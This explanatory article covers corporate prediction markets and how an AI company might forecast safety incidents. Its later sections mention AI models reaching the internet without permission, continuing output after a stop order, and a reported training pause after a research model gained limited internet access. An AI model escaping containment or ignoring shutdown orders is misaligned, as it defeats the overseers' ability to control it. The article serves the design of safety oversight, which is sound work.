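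Good questions are scarce because staff must know something useful about the subject, managers must be unsure what to do about it, and the outcome must be clear enough to settle the bets. The last condition can be hard to meet. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of asking which party will control the US Senate. The organiser has to decide what happens in a 50–50 split, how to count independents who side with a party, and whether a senator who often votes against his party counts towards its majority. A precise rule settles the bets, but traders may then be forecasting something slightly different from what anybody wanted to know.

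Even a correct forecast may not change a decision. If a team is already working as fast as it can, a forecast that it will be late won't help it finish sooner. Berg found that managers of projects that were on time had no interest in the market, while managers of late projects had no time for it. Groups that already produced forecasts often saw no need for better ones, and groups that didn't were unsure what to ask or how to use the answers. Vendors and organisers had little settled advice to offer. A report for the Institute for the Future (IFTF) describes a meeting on company prediction markets where participants agreed on surprisingly little about how to use them.

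Managers may not notice when a market improves their decisions. If a company makes 20 comparable decisions a year and gets 60% of them right, a market that raises this rate by a fifth, to 72%, would increase the average number of good decisions from 12 to 14.4. Most companies would pay for that gain. But if luck affects each decision independently, about one time in four the year with the market would look no better than the year without it. Even with 78 Ford forecasts to compare, Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the market's advantage, and an executive who looks at only a few results has much less evidence.

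### Would managers accept the same news from a computer?

Nuño Sempere, one of the report's three authors, doubts Hanson's view that managers fear accurate forecasts, because companies readily buy machine-learning systems that forecast sales and supply problems. Managers with that fear should resist these systems too. Sempere therefore favours explanations based on the high cost and low usefulness of prediction markets.

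On the forum where Yagudin and colleagues reposted their report, a reader replied that a computer's forecast is less threatening than a market's. It usually isn't visible to the whole staff, and it often concerns matters that executives aren't expected to predict. The reply is persuasive for projects. A program that predicts next month's demand for printers does not reveal that 40 engineers think their director's schedule is unrealistic. Sempere's argument works better for sales forecasts, which HP and Intel used their systems for, because there a market competes directly with software that needs no traders.

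Misha Yagudin, a co-author of the report, doesn't accept Sempere's assumption that companies would have adopted markets if they were worth having, because good management techniques often go unused. Co-author Eli Lifland's best guess was that, at an average company, few employees wanted to make forecasts and few people wanted to change how things were done. He gave a 25% chance that the main reason was outside the report's four conditions, most of it for the possibility that companies had made a mistake in giving markets up. In a Twitter poll on the question, political disruption won comfortably, but Hanson had shared the poll with his followers.

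### What became of the markets at HP and Google

HP's sales markets seem to have ended when the company's collaboration with Caltech did, according to Yagudin and colleagues. HP remained interested enough to run later markets on the price of memory chips. There is no sign that the original markets embarrassed anyone. They slightly improved on the official forecasts, and HP's forecasters apparently used the results. Once the researchers had finished, HP's own staff would have had to recruit traders and run sessions to gain a few percentage points of accuracy.

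The end of Google's first market is harder to explain. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, date it to 2005–2007 and say it "showed promise," but don't explain why it ended. Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday*, based partly on conversations with Google employees, writes that it wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. But Bo Cowgill, who helped start it, worked full-time at Google until 2009, so either the market lasted beyond 2007 or at least one founder was still there when it stopped. Varian's account, that the best questions were too sensitive, could also explain why nobody fought to keep it. None of these accounts mentions executives closing it over a bad forecast.

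In 2020 a group of Google employees started a second market, called Gleangen, to deal with the uncertainty of the pandemic. By December 2021 it had collected over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees, about seven times as many people as had traded in the first market. They forecast the course of Covid-19, engineering milestones and technology trends. Any employee could propose a question, and moderators reviewed the wording. Successful forecasters earned badges and the right to make larger trades.

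Schwarz and Taylor, who worked at Google, describe the market as fairly accurate on its first 200 probability questions. Their evidence is a calibration chart that combines all subjects. Such a chart can look good even when staff greatly overestimate their own projects' chances, as happened in the first market. The article was also an advertisement that ended by inviting companies to discuss building a similar platform with Google.

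The employees who spoke to Alexander saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to Gleangen when making decisions. Its most popular use seemed to be helping staff guess when they would have to return to the office. This evidence is hearsay from a few people at an early stage, and executives could have looked at the prices without telling them. Still, Google had solved the problems of software, participation and question-writing that Yagudin and colleagues emphasise, but that does not seem to have led managers to use the forecasts.

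### Closed for bad news or dropped for lack of use?

| Market | What happened | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Four unnamed companies | Senior management closed or limited them | Traders had forecast problems with projects, according to Cowgill and Zitzewitz |
| One Microsoft schedule market | It ended before its planned closing date | Berg gives it as the extreme case of markets that undermined management |
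| Microsoft's other early markets | Groups did not continue after trials | Most found them interesting, according to Berg |
| HP, sales | The markets apparently ended with the research project | No reported conflict |
| Google, first market | It wound down | Founders left, and the best questions were too sensitive |
| Google, second market | It was active in December 2021 | Staff saw little sign that executives used it, according to Astral Codex Ten |

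The evidence better supports lack of use as the explanation for most of these cases. Berg's remark about the early adopters is especially useful because it covers a set of trials at one company, including ones that caused no trouble. The US intelligence agencies' market similarly ended when no office would take responsibility for it. HP's experience also shows that a market can disappear even if it threatens nobody.

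Most evidence of hostility concerns markets on a company's own projects, where staff are most likely to know something managers would rather not hear. Even there, managers rarely need to close a market. They can avoid mentioning its prices, give it no budget and wait for its organiser to change jobs. Anyone studying the market later would put its end down to lack of use, so the number of closures understates how often politics was the cause.

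Berg observed that a company might not repeat a controversial market, but that an uncontroversial one might fail because few people would bother to trade. He concluded that a market needs a committed sponsor senior enough to keep it running when middle managers object.

Some companies have avoided conflict by using markets to rank ideas. General Electric's managers had little interest in forecasts and wanted help assessing new technologies, according to the notes of *Conference on Corporate Applications of Prediction/Information Markets* (2007). Strumpf expected markets for ranking ideas to meet less opposition. But these markets close before the company has tried any of the ideas, so there is no outcome to compare with the prices. GE relied mostly on senior managers' "gut checks" to judge whether the rankings were right. Ford's later markets on car features also had no outside outcome to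 settle the bets, and paid out according to the market's final price. Employees can still share their opinions through such a market, but nobody can use it to show that the managers were too optimistic.

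## Can AI catastrophe and other distant outcomes be put as questions that resolve?

A company can write resolvable questions about events that would warn of danger earlier, such as a model getting out of the computing environment meant to contain it, but it can't usefully ask its staff to bet on human extinction. The markets at HP, Ford and Google mostly settled within months, on undisputed figures and dates, but the worst outcomes of AI might come decades from now or leave nobody to pay the winners.

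### Bets that nobody can collect

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2036. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% still has no reason to pay anything for it, because the dollar would be due only when nobody was alive to spend it. The price would fall to about zero whatever traders believed.

A scored poll has the same flaw. Suppose an employee earns $100 × (1 − squared error), but can collect only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If she believes the chance is 10% and reports 10%, she has a 90% chance of receiving $99, which is worth $89.10. If she reports zero, she has a 90% chance of receiving $100, which is worth $90. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives a corporate version of the problem, in which anyone paid only if the firm survives should report no chance of bankruptcy. An AI company could fix that version by having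 an outside firm hold the prize money, but this wouldn't help with extinction.

A bet could also pay the pessimist first. She receives $100 today and repays a larger sum in 2036 if everyone is still alive. At an interest rate of 5%, someone who sees no risk would break even by repaying $163, and someone who sees a 10% risk by repaying $181. But someone who sees no risk would also break even at $181 if the interest rate were 6.1%. The terms people accept would therefore depend at least as much on how badly they wanted a loan as on what they thought of AI.

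Long waits distort bets even when the winners will be able to collect. At 5% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only 61 cents today. Correcting a mistaken price also earns little. If the market gives a ten-year event a 10% chance and a trader is sure that 5% is right, she can buy No for 90 cents and expect to get back 95, a return of about 0.5% a year. An organiser can pay interest on stakes or use play money, but an employee who expects to leave in three years still has little reason to research an outcome ten years away.

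### How many questions does it take to spot an error?

Rare events also give forecasters very little feedback. Google's staff priced good outcomes at 46%, but they happened only about 20% of the time. A company could detect an error of that size with about 20 independent questions, concluding that prices were too high if five or fewer of the events happened. This test would give a false alarm less than 5% of the time if the true frequency were 46%, and would detect the error 80% of the time if the true frequency were 20%.

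Detecting that events priced at 1% actually happen 3% of the time takes about 240 questions by the same standards. The number of questions needed is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

where p is the price and q is the true frequency. The constant 1.645 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 from requiring an 80% chance of catching a real error. The last column below assumes that a company asks 27 questions a quarter, as Google did, and that all of them are about events with the price shown.

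| Price | True frequency | Independent questions needed | Time needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 46% | 20% | 20 | Less than a quarter |
| 10% | 30% | 20 | Less than a quarter |
| 1% | 3% | 240 | More than 2 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,400 | 22 years |

The formula is slightly too generous for rare events, and an exact calculation gives a figure closer to 260 for the 1% case. Staff underestimate the risk by a factor of three in each of the last three rows, but the company takes longer to find out when the event is rarer.

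The company learns little from a single outcome. If an event priced at 1% happens, that triples the odds that the right figure was 3% rather than 1%. If it doesn't, those odds fall by only about 2%.

These figures also assume that the questions are independent, which is unlikely when they all concern one company's models. A single flaw in its containment software could cause several incidents. By the formula for correlated errors, if every pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.01, 240 questions would be worth about 71 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that above 100. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help, because 500 forecasts of the same incident are all scored against one outcome.

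### What a million public forecasts can show

Public forecasting platforms have far more outcomes to check. A 2026 study in PNAS by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University covered 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts spanned a ten-year period and twelve subject areas, with horizons from a few hours to several years. Overall, they were well calibrated.

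According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the researchers also found that the platforms systematically overestimated the chance of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of those connected with elections. Forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen.

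The bias on technology is the most relevant to an AI company, but it doesn't justify lowering the probability in every forecast of an AI accident. A technology category can include both product launches and accidents, and people who expect launches too soon may still underestimate accidents. Google's staff were too optimistic about their own deadlines and too pessimistic about outside news, so the same group can err in opposite directions on different subjects.

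The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) wrote of the overall result, "Can't beat that," in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Decker (2026) objected in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. The objection is stronger for rare events. A forecaster who gives every model a 1% chance of a serious accident may be well calibrated and still have no idea which model is dangerous.

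The study's data also span only ten years, so they can't show how well people forecast decades ahead. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The abstract of the published version drops that phrase and adds that the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events.

Long-range forecasts take years to test. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries' borders and nuclear status would change. The last of the questions could not be settled until 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded work on AI risk, looked for old forecasts to score because a new experiment would take at least ten years to give results.

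### From a vague worry to three questions

"We may be losing control of our models" is a reasonable worry, but staff can't usefully forecast it. One employee might think control is lost when a model ignores an instruction, and another only when a model copies itself to outside computers and resists deletion. If the first says 40% and the second says 2%, they may disagree only about what the words mean. After an incident, each could claim to have been right.

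A resolvable question needs an observable event, a threshold, a date, a source that will show what happened and a judge for disputed cases. An AI company might replace the worry about control with these three:

| Question | Date | Threshold | Source | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model in training or testing reach the internet without permission? | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | One connection that sends or receives data | Network logs, copied daily to an outside auditor | The auditor |
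| Will the company halt all training of its most capable model because of a safety incident? | Before 1 January 2028 | A halt of at least 72 hours | Computing records and the incident report | A panel of three, two of them outsiders |
| Will a model keep producing output after an order to stop? | Four drills during 2027 | Output more than 35 seconds after the order in any drill | Time stamps from drills that the auditor starts unannounced | The auditor |

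In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. If OpenAI's staff had been forecasting questions like the first two in June 2026, both would probably have resolved Yes within four months. The third question's threshold is based on the same post, in which OpenAI reports that it needs no more than 35 seconds to stop a job's model output.

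A pause is harder to interpret than a late product, because it can be good or bad news. An employee might expect one because she thinks the models are dangerous, or because she trusts management to stop at the first sign of trouble. The company can separate these beliefs by asking whether a specific safety incident will happen, and whether management would halt training within 48 hours if it did.

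Public forecasters had considered safety pauses before. jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, asked on Metaculus whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and the question resolved No for all three companies. Late in 2025, forecasters on a related question gave a 0.1% chance that any of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons.

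OpenAI paused less than nine months after that deadline. The 0.1% may have been an excellent forecast for the question as written, since only a few weeks remained. But it would have misled anyone who took it as the chance that a leading company would pause training in the near future. A series of questions with deadlines in successive years would have been more useful than a single question with a near deadline.

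OpenAI's pause might not have resolved either question Yes even if the dates had been later. A model that reaches the internet may have shown a dangerous capability, or it may have used a connection that somebody left open. A halt to training the "most capable models" might also leave other large training runs going. A month earlier, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. That pause would clearly have failed a test requiring a halt to all large runs. A company's staff could settle such details from internal records, whereas Metaculus can count only pauses that become public.

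Some questions are much easier to judge. *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) covered the same three companies and the same deadline, and resolved Yes for OpenAI and No for the other two. A company can show that a committee exists by producing a document, but the committee may seldom meet or have no power to delay a release. Writers of safety questions often have to choose between an event that is easy to verify and one that is more informative about the danger.

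### When the company does the measuring

Anyone who controls the measurement that settles a bet can win without being good at forecasting. Servan-Schreiber lists manipulated temperature readings among the recent scandals on public betting platforms. An AI company runs many of its own safety tests, keeps the logs and writes the incident reports, so its managers could change how a question resolves.

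The easiest way to lower the forecast without making the model safer would be to test less. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each test run has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one run exposes the fault is 87% with 100 runs but only 33% with 20. If managers cut the testing programme from 100 runs to 20, staff who know about both the fault and the cut should lower their forecast that testing will expose the fault accordingly. The new forecast would be accurate and might reassure a director, but the model would be as dangerous as before.

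A company could also postpone a test until the day after the deadline, end a pause after 71 hours, classify a breach as a fault in the test equipment, or train the model on the particular test until it passes. None of this requires a plan to deceive anyone. Engineers work on whatever their managers measure, and a manager who believes a breach was trivial will look for a way to classify it as trivial.

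Better rules can prevent some of these problems. The question can specify the number and type of tests and resolve as a failure if the company doesn't run them. The auditor can choose the dates and keep some tests secret from the people who train the model. The company can offer contracts on several lengths of pause instead of a single 72-hour threshold, so that restarting an hour early makes little difference.

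Outside checks needn't cover every question. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will verify the answer. A company could collect forecasts on ten questions that are expensive to answer, such as whether a thorough outside investigation would find a given kind of fault in each of ten models. It could then pick one question at random, pay for that investigation and multiply the prize by ten. Managers must not be able to influence the choice, or they could steer investigators away from the model they worry about.

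### Finding early events that matter

A proxy question resolves soon and is meant to give information about an outcome that resolves late or never. An unauthorised connection to the internet, for example, might be a proxy for a later, more serious loss of control. It is hard to know whether the proxy and the later outcome are linked. One aim of a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, described in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether short-term accuracy goes with particular long-term forecasts.

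The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has developed a method of choosing proxies called conditional trees. Interviewers ask people with different views of AI risk which events in the next few years would most change their minds. They then ask how likely each event is, and how likely catastrophe is if the event happens and if it doesn't. Each answer can lead to a question about a later year, which forms the branches of the tree.

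Suppose an employee puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will reach the internet without permission by the end of 2027. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 26%, and if it didn't she would lower it to 6%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% is 10%. One measure of the question's value is the average squared change in her estimate:

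0.2 × (0.26 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.06 − 0.10)² = 0.0064

She should also expect the answer to improve her Brier score on the catastrophe by this amount. A question equally likely to move her to 11% or 9% would score only 0.0001, so the question about the internet is 64 times as informative by this measure.

The institute tested the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). It drew a set of questions from interviews with AI experts and skilled forecasters, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their views on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interview-based questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting platforms.

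This is good evidence that careful interviews lead to better questions, but the measure of information depends on how eight people expected to change their minds. They may not do so as they predicted, and nobody can check whether 26% would be the right figure after a breach. If a company's staff share a mistaken idea of how AI goes wrong, they would also tend to choose the wrong early signs.

Questions are especially valuable when optimists and sceptics disagree on them. If sceptics give a breach a 60% chance by December and optimists give it 5%, a breach favours the sceptics' view by 12 to 1, and no breach by then favours the optimists' by about 2.4 to 1. A company would learn more from a few such questions than from dozens about events that everybody gives a 1% chance.

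A method called choice-matching uses proxies to pay people for forecasts of distant outcomes. Lehmann's example pairs a question about how much of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100 with one about whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. The organiser scores everyone on the 2030 question once its outcome is known. The organiser also groups people who gave similar answers about 2100 and pays each member partly according to the group's average score for 2030. A fusion sceptic who pretends to be an enthusiast joins a group whose 2030 forecasts she thinks are wrong, so she expects to earn less.

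The method depends on people seeing a firm link between the two questions. A study in Warsaw paired residents' willingness to pay for solar panels with the amount they would spend on reforestation. Only 54% of people expected the two to rise together, while up to 25% expected them to move in opposite directions. The link could be just as unreliable for questions about AI. An employee might think catastrophe is likely because dangerous models will behave well in tests, so she would expect fewer early incidents than an optimist does.

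### If we delay the release, will it be safer?

A conditional question is scored only if a stated condition is met. A company deciding whether to delay a model for three months of extra testing could ask how likely a serious incident is if it delays, and how likely one is if it doesn't. Once management decides, the organiser cancels the bets on the question about the rejected option and returns the stakes. Comparing the two prices may not show whether a delay would make the model safer.

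*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives an example from public health. Traders may expect more deaths if a government adopts a measure, even if the measure works, because governments tend to adopt it only when many people are already dying.

The same could happen with delayed models. Suppose a company has 100 sound models and 100 troubled ones, and a delay halves the chance of an incident for both kinds. The company delays 10 of the sound models and 80 of the troubled ones.

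| | Released after a delay | Released at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of an incident, sound model | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of an incident, troubled model | 20% | 40% |
| Sound models | 10 | 90 |
| Troubled models | 80 | 20 |
| Expected incidents | 16.2 | 11.6 |
| Incidents per model | 18% | 11% |

Traders who can't tell the two kinds of model apart would be right to price an incident at 18% after a delay and 11% without one. A director who compared the prices would conclude that extra testing makes models more dangerous. The prices correctly reflect which models the company delays, but they don't measure how a delay affects the risk, which is what the director wanted to know.

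Choosing by lot removes this confusion, because delayed models are then no more likely to have problems than the others. The decision needs only some chance of being made at random, and the organiser can cancel all bets when it isn't. But if the company draws lots one time in twenty, it cancels 95% of the bets, and people have little reason to research them. A responsible company also wouldn't let a coin toss decide whether to release a model it believed to be dangerous. The method is better suited to low-stakes choices, such as which of two good monitoring tools to try first.

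Conditional questions can be useful for forecasting even without random choice. A head of security deciding how many staff to have on call after a release needs to know the chance of an incident if the company releases the model, whatever the cause.

### Paying people when no answer will come

Some researchers have tried scoring people's answers against other people's answers instead of against outcomes. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend any of them. Ordinary scoring is also better whenever the truth will come out in time, so a company should consider these methods only for questions it can't make resolvable.

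Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. The organiser divides forecasters at random into two groups that can't see each other's answers. Each group earns more the closer its median forecast is to the other group's median. If each group expects the other to try to get the answer right, its best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea by having 1,284 people recruited online make forecasts on ten tasks. Those with reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. They were slightly less accurate than people scored on real outcomes, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These two groups also spent about the same time on the questions and consulted a similar number of sources. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters made similar estimates of how far different policies would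 reduce deaths from Covid-19, though nobody could check whether the estimates were right.

The first experiment tested the method under more favorable conditions than a company would provide. Participants had to predict the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whom they had reason to think well informed. At an AI company, two groups of colleagues would predict each other's forecasts. If both groups believed mistaken safety briefings from the company, they could make the same error and still win prizes because their forecasts agreed closely.

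Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using or sharing information that few others have. Suppose an engineer sees an alarming test result and raises her estimate of the chance of an incident from 5% to 30%. Nobody in the other group knows about the result, so she expects that group's median to stay at 5%, and her own group earns most by forecasting 5% too. Using outside superforecasters as the reference group would reduce shared optimism but make this problem worse, because they would know even less about confidential tests. The method might still bring out a doubt that many employees hold but are afraid to express.

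The psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) rewards unpopular opinions if they turn out to be more common than people expected. It asks everyone for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Suppose a company asks its staff whether they expect a serious safety incident within ten years. Everyone predicts that 10% will say yes, and 20% do. Part of each person's score is

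ln(share who gave the answer / share predicted to give it)

Anyone who said yes scores ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, and anyone who said no scores ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. The rest of the score rewards predicting the others' answers accurately. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An employee with doubts should suspect that more colleagues share them than people generally believe, so she expects to score best by admitting them.

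This seems well suited to a company where many people privately doubt the official view and each thinks she is the only one. But the method needs a large group, works only with a fixed list of answers, and assumes that people with the same information would have the same opinion. It also measures only what employees believe, so if 95% of them sincerely think an incident is impossible, the result will reflect that belief whether or not it is right.

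Most experiments on the truth serum don't really test its scoring. Because the formula is hard to explain, researchers usually just tell people that they'll earn most by being honest. That assurance often works. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In another, 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Lehmann also warns that the assurance may be false, since honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest and the method's other assumptions hold. Staff who discovered that it was false might stop trusting the organiser.

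People who play repeatedly can also learn to cheat such systems. A 2014 experiment tested peer prediction, a related method that pays people for how well their reports match. Participants soon coordinated on false answers that earned more than true ones, while a control group that received a fixed payment was more honest. Employees who share an office and a chat channel could coordinate even more easily, and "no risk" would be an obvious choice.

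Peer betting, in which people bet on how common an answer will be among the other participants, has given somewhat better results. Experimenters explained the rewards in full, unlike in most studies of the truth serum. Peer bettors put more effort into finding the right answer than participants with no reward for accuracy, though less than those betting on the real outcome. In a second study, peer betting led to 10% more admissions of breaking safety guidance on infectious disease. That suggests it might help with questions about whether staff follow safety rules, but a very similar method made no difference to honesty in another study.

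### Letting the last trader decide

A self-resolving market pays traders according to its own final forecast, as Ford's later markets on car features did. In the version designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, people take turns giving a probability, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, which is 2% if the organiser wants an average of 50 participants. The market pays the last few people a flat fee and pays everyone else for moving the forecast towards its final value.

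Suppose the forecast of a catastrophe stands at 10% and the engineer raises it to 30%. If the market closes at f, she receives

$100 × [f × ln(0.30/0.10) + (1 − f) × ln(0.70/0.90)]

If later participants find her evidence convincing and the market closes at 40%, she makes $28.87. If they ignore her and it closes at 10%, she loses $11.63.

The flat fee is meant to prevent bluffing. If the next person's forecast determined the engineer's pay, she could announce 99%, and a poorly informed colleague might believe her and repeat it. She would then earn more than if she had honestly announced 49%. Under the actual rules, several people with their own information must follow her before anyone's forecast can determine her pay, so a bluff is much less likely to last.

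Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and that their information is independent, given the true answer. Colleagues who attended the same briefing violate the second assumption. Their forecasts may converge on what they heard there, and no outcome will ever prove them wrong. Everyone repeating the same forecast is also an equilibrium. The researchers see a reason for traders to avoid it, since it pays almost nobody anything, but employees who fear their managers may choose it anyway.

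The researchers had not tested their market on real people, and there is little other evidence. Psychologists once used an ordinary prediction market to forecast which published experiments would hold up when other researchers repeated them. The repeat experiments took so long that the organisers settled the bets at the final prices, and none of the traders objected. But when they traded, they had expected the real results to settle their bets, so the episode shows only that people may accept settlement at final prices.

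Newer proposals change how the market settles. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) suggests giving everyone the same amount of play money and choosing the winning side by a random draw, so that a final price of 40% gives Yes a 40% chance of winning. It argues that participants would then share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the true answer would be revealed, though it concedes that part of the reasoning is not fully formal. *Evidence Markets* (2026) would let people submit evidence with or without placing a bet. This could help an engineer whose test result matters more than her probability estimate, but the usual guarantees of honesty weaken when the people who check the evidence also trade.

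*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the last trader in a self-resolving market is "extremely powerful", since their forecast determines what nearly everyone else earns. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts or reserving the last places for trusted people. At an AI company, management would probably decide whom to trust. If it chose senior staff who believed the models were safe, an engineer would earn most by working out what those staff thought and reporting that.

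## How have AI insiders' forecasts compared with outsiders' and with events?

Leaders of AI companies have tended to expect progress sooner than it came, while outside experts and skilled forecasters have tended to expect it later. Nearly all the scored forecasts are about what AI can do, not the harm it causes, so neither record shows whether AI companies' staff are too optimistic about safety. No AI company appears to have published a scored record of its staff's forecasts of safety incidents or test results.

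### Fast progress and avoided harm

People might call an engineer at an AI company optimistic about speed because she expects its next model to do a scientist's work by June, or optimistic about safety because she expects it to do that work without hurting anyone. Evidence about the first belief doesn't settle the second. For example, Google's staff greatly overpriced contracts on finishing projects on time, but that doesn't show they would have underpriced contracts on an accident.

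Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects fast progress but is not confident that it will go well. *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes his prediction that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things." The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also attributes to him a 25% estimate of the chance of human extinction within a few decades. The institute took that figure from a news article, and he may have meant a wider range of disasters.

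Outside experts also think that faster progress would be more dangerous. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

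| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An employee who shares the panel's view and becomes convinced that progress will be rapid should therefore worry more about catastrophe. A high price in a company's market on its next model passing a difficult test by June would not show that the staff were complacent.

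Forecasts of harm also depend on how much harm the question specifies. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. But in a survey a month earlier, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The groups that thought such an event more likely were also more hopeful overall, so a company would learn little about the risks its staff expect by asking whether they are "optimistic about AI".

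### Four months of argument in 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, the tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For outcomes after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts.

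The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
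| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. But not all specialists are insiders, and the medians don't separate company employees from academics and other researchers.

Superforecasters and specialists disagreed about how dangerous powerful AI would be, as well as how soon it would arrive. A follow-up survey asked both groups to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or would have transformed the world to a similar degree. Superforecasters then raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, six times the superforecasters' figure.

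Months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that they looked for evidence supporting their existing views, especially on distant questions whose outcomes were unlikely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

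Participants gave more mundane explanations in comments under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the original reasoning by the time it arrived. The same person felt no connection with teammates who were "just a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames," so anonymity may make it harder for a dissenter to persuade colleagues. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

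The way the institute asked for small probabilities may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most specialists had already formed a view and superforecasters were used to probabilities. But the institute had not tested this on either group, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

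### Scoring the tournament against events

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about AI's performance on difficult tests. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

| Test | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
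| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the specialists did so by less. General improvements in AI models raised performance on all four measures, so the results are not independent tests of forecasting skill.

The specialists did no better than the superforecasters across all 38 questions, and their forecasts about green technology suggest a reason to discount their success with AI. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure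 was 0.01 million.

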